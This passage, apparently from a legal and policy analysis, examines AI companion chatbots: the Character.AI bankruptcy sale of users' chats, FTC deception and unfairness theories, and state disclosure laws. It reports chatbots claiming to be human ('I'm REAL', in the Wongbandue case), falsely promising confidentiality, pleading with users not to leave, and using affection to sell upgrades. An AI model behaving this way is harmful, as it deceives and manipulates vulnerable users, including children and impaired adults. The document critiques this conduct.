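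Bankruptcy also pauses most lawsuits against the company. Governments may continue cases that enforce consumer law, so Kentucky can still seek an injunction, but it cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. The company has agreed to two sales that would bring in roughly $52 million. At $2,000 per violation, penalties for about 26,000 violations would equal that amount, without counting what the company owes other creditors.

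Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect consumers in any sale. Their concern about children was that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains. The company had introduced those restrictions in stages, and the Kentucky Attorney General found fault with each:

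| Date | What Character.AI introduced | Kentucky's objection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A suicide-prevention pop-up, a revised notice that the AI is not a person, and an alert after an hour's use | Below even a low industry standard |
| December 2024 | Only reviewed characters for minors, and a more prominent notice | Users continued to report harmful exchanges in 2025 |
| March 2025 | Reports to parents on time spent and favourite characters | No chat content, and a child could avoid the reports by changing an email address |
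| November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Children could give a false age, and a replacement feature showed romantic and violent stories |

The last change was the most substantial. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company called its steps "more conservative than our peers". The change also drove away some of the company's most devoted users, so a new owner trying to make the loss-making app profitable would have a reason to bring them back. Kentucky has asked for an injunction that would bind the company's successors, but the sale may close before a court rules on the request. Even without an injunction, a new owner would have to obey state consumer law, but enforcing that law could require another investigation and lawsuit.

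The states asked for nine conditions on any buyer of the platform and its users' data. None of these conditions appeared in the standard contract that the company filed on 5 November to sell the app and other assets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The judge, Brendan Shannon, had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules, but he could still write conditions into the order approving the sale.

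### The sale of intimate chats

The conversations are sensitive and valuable. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), citing California's attorney general, reports that Character.AI holds chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat is linked to a user's profile, and the data include the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some users had confided in personas posing as therapists or doctors.

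Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, recounts from the states' October filing that when two consumer groups tested a "therapist" persona on the platform, it told them that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". This is one of the clearest cases in which a persona's show of loyalty could mislead someone about a fact, because a user who knows that the therapist is software might still believe that the conversation is private.

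US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break a company's own privacy policy. The court can approve such a sale only after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed and if nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws. The dispute is therefore partly about what "sell" means. The attorneys general say the company promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The company says it is selling a working platform, and that the chats are moving with it so that users can keep their accounts (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, but a person who confided in a persona may care more about who can read the chats than about what the transaction is called.

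For a time, users could not find out who was behind the opening bid in the sale. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder the next day, with an offer of $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Dupré reports that Shannon approved the opening bid on condition that the company disclose the name, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the sale.

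Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, the company announced on 2 December. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer would get the app, the brand, the AI models and the adult users' accounts. Disney, which demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove Disney characters, would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

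The terms exclude under-18s' accounts and data, which meets much of the states' objection. But the exclusion works only for minors the company has identified, so the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult could still be transferred. The models are a further problem because Kentucky alleges that the company used children's conversations to improve them, and deleting a child's account would not remove what a model had already learned from it. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether it had the right to use the data.

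As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed approval from Shannon, who was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month. Smirks and Pangs says it is committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. Unless the sale order makes that commitment binding, the new owner could change the limits on minors as freely as the old one introduced them, subject to state law.

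## When does simulated affection count as deception?

Kentucky argues that a persona's pretended friendship can be unlawful in its own right, but no court has yet decided the question. The answer probably depends on what the persona claims, what the user already knows and whether money is involved. The table gives a judgment on five situations under the FTC's tests for deception and unfairness.

| Situation | Case for deception | Case for unfairness |
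|---|---|---|
| 1. A chatbot says it is human | Strong | Possible, but rarely needed |
| 2. A labelled AI says "I miss you" | Weak | Weak |
| 3. A persona pleads when the user says goodbye | Weak | Fairly strong if the pleading costs users money or health |
| 4. Affection leads into a paid upgrade | Fairly strong if the message hides its sales purpose | Possible where users spend heavily |
| 5. An advertisement promises care or better wellbeing | Strong for measurable benefits, weak for "care" | Rarely needed |

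### A chatbot that says it is human

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot he believed was a woman. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) tells the story from Wongbandue's family's account and the chat transcript. Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration his job required. By early 2025 he was sometimes confused, had got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. He had begun chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a variant of a persona that Meta had launched in 2023 with the likeness of the celebrity Kendall Jenner.

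The whole conversation was about a thousand words long. Wongbandue never asked for romantic role-play, but the chatbot flirted with him and suggested meeting in person. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!", and later gave him a New York address and a door code. On the evening of 25 March he hurried towards the train station with a suitcase. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

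Meta had labelled the chatbot as AI in two places. A line at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate", but the first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the persona's name. A blue tick, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, appeared beside the persona's picture.

These facts strongly support a deception claim. "I'm REAL" was a false express claim made in answer to a direct question. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and this one plainly influenced what Wongbandue did next. The labels would probably not be an adequate defense for Meta, because the FTC considers the overall impression, and an emphatic assurance in the conversation is likely to outweigh a small "AI" under the chatbot's name.

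The FTC would not have to show that anyone at Meta intended the lie. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) take the same approach to ethics in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, arguing that a machine can create false beliefs without anyone intending it, so we should look at the person deceived and the harm done. Meta would also struggle to call the answer a freak event, because its internal rules for chatbots, more than 200 pages long, did not restrict them from telling users they were real people. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta personas were still telling users this.

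The case for deception is weakest on the "reasonable consumer" test. Meta offered Billie to Messenger users in general, so the FTC would have to consider how an ordinary adult would understand the exchange. Meta could argue that most adults would take "I'm REAL" as part of a game, and that Wongbandue's confusion was unusual. That would be a good argument if a user had set up a romantic story and asked in character whether Billie was real, but it is much less convincing when someone asks sincerely and more than once, because a reasonable person in doubt would do the same.

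Evidence about how older people understand AI labels would help here, but the FTC's current study may not provide it. The agency's order to the seven companies groups all users aged 25 or over together. The leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) pointed this out in a letter that cited Wongbandue's death and asked the FTC to examine the effects of chatbots on older and disabled people.

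To establish deception, the FTC would only have to show that the claim was likely to mislead. That finding would not make Meta liable for the man's death. His family would have to prove in a separate suit that the false answer legally caused his fall in the dark.

### A labelled AI that says "I miss you"

Suppose instead that an adult has seen a clear notice, understands that a language model writes the replies, and opens the app to find the message "I miss you". The app isn't selling anything at that moment. The operator has three defences: the user knows the chatbot is software, the affection is fiction, and adults may choose to enjoy it.

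The comparison with fiction has some support in philosophy. *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) uses stage magic to discuss speaking machines. A theatre audience knows the magician has not sawn anyone in half, and nobody calls the show a fraud. In legal terms, an operator would compare the persona's affection to puffery, or to a subjective claim that nobody can test.

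The argument from choice also deserves weight, because not all users are desperate. net.wars' *Intimacy capitalism* recounts a talk by Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, who says that people in relationships with AI are often not as isolated as others imagine, and some are happily married. Devlin still frequently reminds people that "your AI does not love you back".

Critics reply that people respond socially to machines even when they know they are machines. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) recalls that the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's inventor, knew ELIZA was only a program but asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In experiments published in 1994, people who knew they were dealing with machines still treated two voices from one computer as two individuals, and the same voice on two computers as one.

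These examples show a social reaction, which is not the same as a false belief. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who study social robots, argue that human-like signals trigger emotions directly, before a person has formed any theory about what the machine feels. In their words, "Applied anthropomorphism does not require any false beliefs." They use this argument to defend such machines against the charge of deception, and it would also help a chatbot operator. But it implies that simulated affection can influence people who have read and understood every notice, which strengthens the case that a persona can manipulate them.

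Other writers do identify a false belief, namely that the relationship is mutual. Sherry Turkle has written that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Monti (2026) cites research on social robots in which the deception is the belief that the robot can return a person's feelings and deserves to have them returned. Some users may well believe this, but those in the Elon survey who agreed that AI cares about them may have meant only that the replies are kind.

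#### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, disagrees with Turkle about simulated feeling but gives critics of companion apps a different argument. He writes about physical robots, though his distinctions apply equally well to chatbots:

- **External state deception** is a misleading signal about the outside world, such as the address of the apartment where Billie claimed to be waiting.
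- **Superficial state deception** is a signal that the machine has a capacity or feeling it actually lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** is a signal that conceals a capacity or state the machine actually has.

Danaher thinks that simulated feeling of the superficial kind is usually not deception, based on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. We can't see into another person's mind, so we judge whether a partner loves us by their behaviour, and Danaher argues that we should judge machines by the same evidence. If a robot's affectionate behaviour is consistent and sufficiently complete, we are justified in treating the affection as genuine. If the robot professes affection and then acts against the person's interests, it may be a false friend. Danaher is making a claim about evidence and takes no position on what feelings ultimately are.

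Critics of the approach include Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception*. Language models raise a particular difficulty for it. Kirk and colleagues made the same model warmer or colder by adjusting one direction in its internal activity. If a developer can set the level of affection before a conversation begins, a warm reply is poor evidence of any feeling towards that user. Hormones and drugs can also change human affection, but human friendships don't involve a company that sets the level of affection and charges for the relationship.

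Danaher is much more critical of hidden states. A standard example is a robot that turns its eyes away, as if to give someone privacy, while a hidden camera keeps recording. In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger classify such cases as "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which human-like features give a misleading impression of what a machine is doing. Danaher suggests always asking whose motives the signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian through letters that Cyrano secretly wrote.

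The best argument against the operator in the "I miss you" case is that a user can know the companion is an AI without knowing that the operator has tuned its affection to increase revenue. Chai's system, for instance, drafted several replies and sent the one most likely to keep the user engaged. A persona that professes concern for a user while such a system selects its replies seems close to the robot with the hidden camera.

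Danaher describes hidden state deception by a companion as betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thin" relations, such as a sale, and "thick" ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. He argues that a company that markets a machine as a friend should not escape those duties just because the friend is a machine.

#### Turning the argument into a legal claim

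The FTC would have to present the hidden motive as a misleading omission, arguing that reasonable users expect a companion's affection to serve them and that the operator failed to correct this expectation. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) offers some support because it treats steering an AI system's output against consumers' reasonable expectations as possible deception. But the FTC has not said that it would apply this principle to commercial objectives as well as ideological ones.

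The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre, urged the agency in its comments on the proposal to be careful about inferring what consumers expect in such a new market. Users generally know that a subscription business wants to keep its subscribers, as an operator would point out, but they may not suspect that the company selected a particular "I miss you" for its effect on retention.

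A survey could test whether users would act differently if they knew that a company trained a persona's affection to retain them. Researchers could ask users what they think determines the affection, tell half of them about the training, and compare how many in each half would still pay for the persona or confide in it. Without such evidence, "I miss you" from a clearly labelled AI is probably not deceptive. This conclusion is weakest in its assumption about what users understand. If a survey proved that assumption wrong, and company documents confirmed that the operator tuned the persona for retention, the claim that the operator misled users by omission would become credible.

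### The comparison with paid human warmth

Waiters and hotel receptionists are also paid to be warm. People don't accuse a hotel of deception when its staff say they are delighted to see a guest, so payment alone can't make a persona's affection objectionable.

But the hotel differs from the app in several ways. The guest can see that the receptionist is at work. The receptionist may actually like the guest, has a conscience, goes home at the end of a shift, and is unlikely to beg the guest not to check out. Their relation also remains thin in Margalit's sense, whereas a companion app sells a thick one. A hotel also cannot test several versions of every sentence and use the one that brings back the most guests, though this difference is partly a matter of degree, since hotel chains also script greetings and track repeat bookings.

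A spirit medium may be a closer comparison. Wendy Grossman, who writes net.wars, compares the companies' power over users with a medium's power over a client who believes only the medium can reach a dead relative. Sue-Anne Teo, whose term "intimacy capitalism" describes the combination of human-like design, profit, data collection and dark patterns, replied that mediums do not scale. The comparison helps explain dependence but is less useful for proving deception, because an informed app user may believe nothing false about the companion, unlike the medium's client, who believes something false about the dead.

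Therapists are paid for attention too, and their professional duties limit how they may use a client's trust. Danaher mentions the duties lawyers owe clients and trustees owe beneficiaries as another possible model for companion robots. Lawmakers could impose such duties on chatbot operators without deciding whether a machine can be a friend, but they would have to extend the duties well beyond the few professions now covered.

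The comparison with paid warmth suggests that a persona's affection becomes deceptive when the persona denies that the affection depends on payment. "I would talk to you even if you never paid" is an ordinary false claim if the app locks the persona when the subscription ends. The FTC could prove it false from the payment settings, without having to decide whether a machine can feel emotion.

### A persona that pleads when the user says goodbye

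Pleading is hard to classify as deception because the persona may not say anything false. "Please stay" is a request. "I'll be lonely without you" implies a feeling, but a user can disbelieve it and stay anyway. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues, curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, and a user can feel either without believing that the chatbot would suffer. Even the most effective line, that the chatbot had one more thing to say, was true as long as it then said something.

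A chatbot's pleading is better described as manipulation than as deception. Philosophers often define manipulation by how an influence works, for example by putting pressure on people or bypassing their judgment. On these accounts, a person can be manipulated without believing anything false. The Center for Democracy & Technology's report *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) similarly defines dark patterns as "deceptive or manipulative design choices" that may undermine people's autonomy or well-being. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) names two traits that could make pleading effective. The relationship has no natural endpoint, and companions tend to arouse protective impulses. A user may feel protective towards a persona without believing that it can be hurt, just as a reader may worry about a character in a novel.

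The FTC Act does not prohibit manipulation as such. The FTC would most naturally challenge it as unfair, since unfairness does not require a falsehood. Atleson wrote in his post that a product's design or use can violate the Act if it is unfair. The FTC would still have to prove a substantial injury that users cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

Users gain little from a chatbot's pleading, and an operator could remove it and keep the rest of the product. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* argues that a companion can offer emotional support without claiming to have feelings of its own. This is consistent with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmer chatbots did not improve people's wellbeing more than cooler ones did.

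An operator's argument that users can avoid the injury by closing the app is strong for someone who met the persona 15 minutes ago, but weaker for someone who has talked to it every day for a year. Huntington argues in *AI Companions and Family Law* that users experience these relationships as real and that their attachment makes them vulnerable to exploitation. Users also cannot easily compare apps for such pleading in advance, because the persona pleads with them only when they try to leave, and by then they may already be attached.

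#### What the FTC would have to prove about injury

Injury is the hardest part of an unfairness case to prove. The FTC has said that emotional impact ordinarily isn't enough, and in the experiments even the most effective tactic extended people's stay by less than 90 seconds. The agency would need evidence of lost money or a risk to health.

The best financial evidence would come from a randomized test in which some subscribers who try to cancel receive a plea and others a neutral reply. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30,000 subscribers try to cancel each month, the price is $20 a month, and the plea persuades an extra 5% of them to stay for one more month. Those 1,500 people pay $30,000 in total, or $360,000 over a year if this happens every month. Each person loses only $20, but the FTC can count small losses to many people as substantial.

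The operator would reply that these subscribers lost nothing because they received another month of the service. The FTC would have to show that they did not want the extra month. It could point to subscribers who never opened the app again, tried to cancel again within days or asked for their money back. In the farewell experiments, the researchers read some participants' continued conversations and found that most of these participants had repeated that they wanted to go. This suggests that many people who stay do so unwillingly, although none of these participants was paying for a subscription.

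A case about health would need evidence linking harm to the companion's pleas to stay, not just to heavy use of the app. Time-stamped chats might show a persona repeatedly talking someone out of going to bed, and medical records might show the consequences. A comparison with similar users whose companions didn't plead with them to stay would be stronger evidence. The FTC may act against a practice that is only likely to cause injury, so it wouldn't have to wait for many people to become ill. It would still need a sound basis for predicting harm, and *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* notes a lack of research on the effects of companion AI, especially its long-term effects.

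ICLE also argues that an unfairness claim over inaccurate chatbot answers would treat speech itself as the injury, which would conflict with free-speech law. Pleading differs from inaccurate answers, but an operator could make the same argument about it. A case about charges that people paid after trying to cancel would be less vulnerable to that argument than one about hurtful words.

A chatbot's pleas for a user to stay are better treated as unfair than as deceptive, and the case for unfairness is strongest when they interfere with cancelling a paid subscription. A plea that only delays someone's bedtime by a minute is unlikely to meet the test for unfairness.

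Some legal scholars would use areas of law other than deception law. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) summarises a forthcoming article by Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who wants judges to apply product liability to AI software. Users could then sue over a defective design or missing warning without proving deception, though they would still have to show harm.

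Huntington, a family law professor at Columbia, thinks the FTC's powers and liability rules may provide some relief but do not account for the relationship between user and companion. Family law already deals with abuse, neglect and unequal power between people who are close, and Huntington would apply its lessons to the unequal power between technology companies and their users. This perspective suits cases where a companion pleads with its user, because the damage may build up over months of small appeals. But family law was made for relationships between people, and Huntington accepts that a companion only gives its user the illusion of being loved. Lawmakers would have to place any new duties on the operator.

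### Affection that leads into a paid upgrade

A chatbot's "I miss you" has a different meaning when a request for payment follows. The researcher Claire Boine downloaded Replika and set it to friendship mode. Within three minutes, after 16 messages, it wrote, "I miss you… Can I send you a selfie of me right now?" The app then displayed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly. Figueroa retells Boine's 2023 account, which describes a technique similar to one alleged in the advocacy groups' complaint to the FTC.

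The case for calling this deception is fairly strong because the persona presents a sales prompt as a personal gesture. A reasonable user in friendship mode would probably take the offer of a selfie as part of the chat, not as an advertisement. The FTC staff's 2024 post *Succor Borne Every Minute* warns against exploiting people's relationships with chatbots and says that AI output should clearly separate paid content from the rest. Showing the price before the user pays would not necessarily solve the problem, since a seller can break the law by using deception to make first contact.

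In 2019 the FTC sued the owner of the dating service Match.com for allegedly using fake love-interest advertisements to trick people into subscribing, a case that Chen and Hiniker cite. The case resembles Replika's in the use of apparent romantic interest to sell a subscription, but Match.com's consumers could believe that a real person was interested in them, which a Replika user has no reason to think. The suit is an example of what the FTC has been willing to allege, not a precedent about chatbots.

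Figueroa proposes a general rule that would separate commercial from non-commercial conversation and prohibit undisclosed promotion in emotional exchanges. He argues that people talk to a companion expecting care, and that an advertisement in the same voice changes the meaning of the whole conversation. He would find advertisements for outside products even more troubling than upgrade offers. For example, a companion might recommend a brand of sleeping pill to someone who has just confided that they lie awake at night.

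Such a separation is difficult when the company sells the conversation itself. A narrower version might work, in which the persona never makes offers and the app shows them on a separate, clearly labelled screen. The offers would no longer be disguised, although the operator could still time the screen to appear when the user is most emotional.

The operator's best defence is that the blurred picture and the price show users they are being sold something before they pay, and that nobody can be fooled twice. To overcome it, the FTC would need to know what first-time users expected when they tapped on the picture, and how many of them then paid. Boine's experience was also a single test. The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026) gives broader evidence from the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined. It counts 171 instances of human-like features alongside the 276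 dark patterns, and says the apps probably combine the two to increase engagement, encourage disclosures and promote paid features. But it infers this intention from the apps' design, so the FTC would still want the companies' own documents.

Unfairness might cover users who spend heavily. Figueroa mentions a man who paid $10,000 for extras in a virtual-girlfriend app. That loss would meet the injury requirement far more easily than a few lost minutes would. But the amount alone doesn't establish whether the app pressured him or he liked what he was buying.

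### An advertisement that promises care or better wellbeing

Holohan and Müller (2024) quote Replika's website, which offered "The AI companion who cares" and "an empathetic friend". An operator might also advertise that its app reduces anxiety or loneliness. The FTC could challenge both kinds of promise, but it would need very different proof for each.

To show that the slogan "who cares" is false, the FTC might argue, as several critics do, that software cannot care about anyone. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes researchers who consider Replika's promise of "friendship" misleading because only a person could provide it. Philosophy News' *The Precautionary Approach to AI* likewise calls it dishonest for a chatbot to claim to be anyone's friend. Danaher, however, holds that a robot can be a genuine friend if it consistently and completely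 behaves like one. If the FTC relied on the critics' view, it would have to win this philosophical argument in court, and the operator would also call the slogan puffery.

The puffery defence is weaker if the operator advertises to lonely people, as Monti says Replika does. The FTC would then ask how an ordinary lonely person understands the slogan, and care is the main thing the product appears to offer. The agency would probably do better to argue that "who cares" implies that the operator designed the companion to serve its users' interests. Training goals and internal tests could prove or disprove that. The accuracy warnings that ICLE quotes from several AI companies would not help the operator, because users cannot learn the purpose of the affection from "outputs may contain errors".

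A claim that an app reduces anxiety or loneliness is much easier to challenge, because researchers can measure both. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, cites DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado as recent FTC cases over misrepresenting what an AI product could do. Health claims are presumptively material, so the dispute would mainly be about whether the company's evidence supports its claim.

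The evidence has to match the claim closely. The experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube might support a claim that a conversation can make people feel less lonely for a while, at least for the product tested. They would not support a promise of lasting improvement in mental health. Neither would the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which emotional conversations with a chatbot left people no better off after a month than a single session did. An operator that made such a promise without a good study of its own app would probably lose if challenged.

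Companies can make deception harder to prove by choosing vaguer words. A slogan such as "here to help you feel heard" promises no result that a trial could measure, so the FTC would have to find out what lonely readers think it means.

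## What must the apps disclose in US states, and do the disclosures work?

Several US states now require the operator of a companion chatbot to tell users that it is an AI, in some states every few hours, even if nobody was deceived. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with a companion chatbot law as of 1 September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California enacted a second law on 10 September and New York on 28 October, bringing the total to at least 14 laws in the twelve states.

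Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of chatbot. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states, and it was compiled before either of the two newest laws was signed. Its extra states are Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. JCOTS's figure of 16 states probably reflects a similarly wide definition.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

California and Washington define a companion chatbot by what it can do. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243), it is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition applies whether or not the operator meant the product to be a friend. Washington's definition is almost the same but does not mention social needs. That extra condition seems more likely to narrow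 California's law than to widen it, if it has any effect, because a chatbot must meet it in addition to the others. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) suggests instead that it may widen the law.

In New York and Oregon, the definition depends on how the chatbot behaves. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) describes a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Oregon's wording is very close. A persona that remembers everything and declares its love every day, but never asks an unprompted question about the user's feelings, would arguably fall outside both laws. An operator could therefore avoid the notice requirement by training its personas not to ask such questions.

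The choice of definition matters most for general-purpose chatbots. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect California's definition to include some of them, even if nobody markets them for company. New York exempts systems mainly designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that this describes ChatGPT. If that argument succeeded, New York would not require notices in much of the personal conversation that people have with AI, since far more companion users in the Elon survey had used ChatGPT than Character.AI.

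Some states avoid this problem with a much broader definition. The laws of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to any conversational AI service open to the public that primarily simulates human conversation, according to Eichen's *chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut in the same group.

New York's second law is also broad. A late version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. It limits how chatbots may behave towards minors but doesn't change the older notice rule. From January 2027, a general-purpose chatbot in New York may therefore have to stop telling minors that it has feelings, without having to regularly remind users that it is an AI.

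Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots that serve business purposes or some other narrow function. In California, Oregon and Washington, the exemptions cover customer service bots, research and productivity tools, game characters that can talk only about the game, and stand-alone voice assistants. In California and Washington, but not Oregon, a voice assistant loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship or tends to provoke emotional responses. Oregon also exempts software used solely for education, financial services or patient care. Washington exempts teaching tools only if they keep to a curriculum and offer no open-ended companionship. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to have the rules written to exempt some of their key products.

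### Who may sue, and for how much

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's notice rule. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). An operator that had shown no notices since then would have faced at most about $5.9 million in penalties by 5 December 2026, if a court counted one violation a day.

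California and Oregon let users sue over violations. Under California's SB 243, a person injured by a violation can recover the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Oregon sets the same amount. SB 243 does not specify whether each missing reminder is a separate violation. If it is, a teenager who had 50 long sessions without a reminder could claim $50,000, but only after showing that the missing reminders caused an injury.

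Washington treats a violation of its chatbot law as an unfair or deceptive practice under its Consumer Protection Act. Users can sue under that Act, but the chatbot law sets no fixed sum for damages. The Act also requires an injury to "business or property", so a user whose only injury was emotional would probably have no claim.

California's second law, known as Adam's Law, changes the remedies for children. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI, whose chatbot he had used, supported the bill. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could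 therefore bring up to $50 million in penalties, far more than New York could collect for a year of missing notices.

However, Adam's Law makes a child's own claim harder, because it moves the notices for minors out of SB 243, whose fixed $1,000 will no longer apply to them. A child, or a parent on the child's behalf, will have to prove actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

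New York's second law also leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The Senate's text sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the remedies could also include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

### The notices compared

The table sets out the AI notices and break reminders in the four main laws and in Adam's Law.

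| Law | In force from | AI notice for all users | Additional rules for minors | When the rules for minors apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | At the start (once a day is enough) and every 3 hours | None | – |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | AI notice, and every 3 hours a reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI (until the end of 2026) | The operator knows the user is a minor |
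| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | At the start and every 3 hours | AI notice at the start and every hour | The operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Only if a reasonable person would believe the chatbot is human | AI notice, and every 3 hours a reminder to take a break and that the output is artificial | The operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor |
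| California, Adam's Law | 1 July 2027 for the rules on notices and time | SB 243's rule continues | AI notice repeated "periodically", usage reminders, and default limits of 1 hour a session and 2 hours a day | The operator must determine every user's age or protect everyone as a child |

In California and Oregon, an operator must notify most adults that the chatbot is an AI only if they might otherwise mistake it for a human. The maker of an app with "AI companion" in its name could argue that its users never make this mistake. New York and Washington rule out that argument by requiring the notice in every case.

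Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. The rule covers adults as well as minors. It comes closest to addressing the problem in Thongbue Wongbandue's case, in which the persona contradicted Meta's AI labels.

Connecticut requires reminders at the same intervals as Washington, and Hawaii already requires hourly reminders for minors. Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for everyone. Sources disagree about Georgia. Gluck and Fryc list an hourly reminder for minors, while MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) mentions only the three-hour one. Gluck thinks some operators may show hourly notices to all users because that is easier than working out who is a minor.

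All twelve states also require operators to refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. For credible and imminent threats involving a child, Adam's Law also requires the operator to either alert the parents or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher describes this only as a duty to alert parents.

The rules for minors do little if operators can avoid knowing who is a minor. SB 243's rules for minors apply only when the operator actually knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that never asks a user's age may have no extra duties to that user. Oregon's standard is stricter because it covers users the operator has reason to believe are minors, such as one who keeps mentioning ninth-grade homework.

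Adam's Law goes further. Operating systems and app stores will pass an age bracket to the app, and the operator must use it. For users who arrive through a web browser, the operator will have to use methods such as facial age estimation or identity documents. Eichen and Leong note that under the proposed regulations, a user's own statement of their age is not enough. In Italy, the Garante's technicians easily got past Replika's age gate, which relied on users stating their own age.

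California seems to have left a six-month gap between its two laws, during which apps would not have to remind children to take breaks. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors on 1 January 2027, but its own notices and time limits don't start until 1 July.

### A 15-year-old who chats for four hours

Suppose a 15-year-old girl opens a companion app at 4 pm and chats until 8 pm without a pause. All the laws cover the app, which is aimed at adults and labelled clearly enough that no reasonable person would take the persona for a human. She would be due these notices:

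| Law | The operator knows she is 15 | The operator takes her for an adult |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 4 pm and 7 pm: not a human | The same |
| California, 2026 | AI notice at no set time; 7 pm: take a break, and this is an AI | None |
| California, January to June 2027 | None | None |
| Washington | 4, 5, 6 and 7 pm, and 8 pm if she continues: this is an AI | 4 pm and 7 pm |
| Oregon | AI notice at no set time; 7 pm: take a break, and this is an AI | None, unless there was reason to believe she was a minor |
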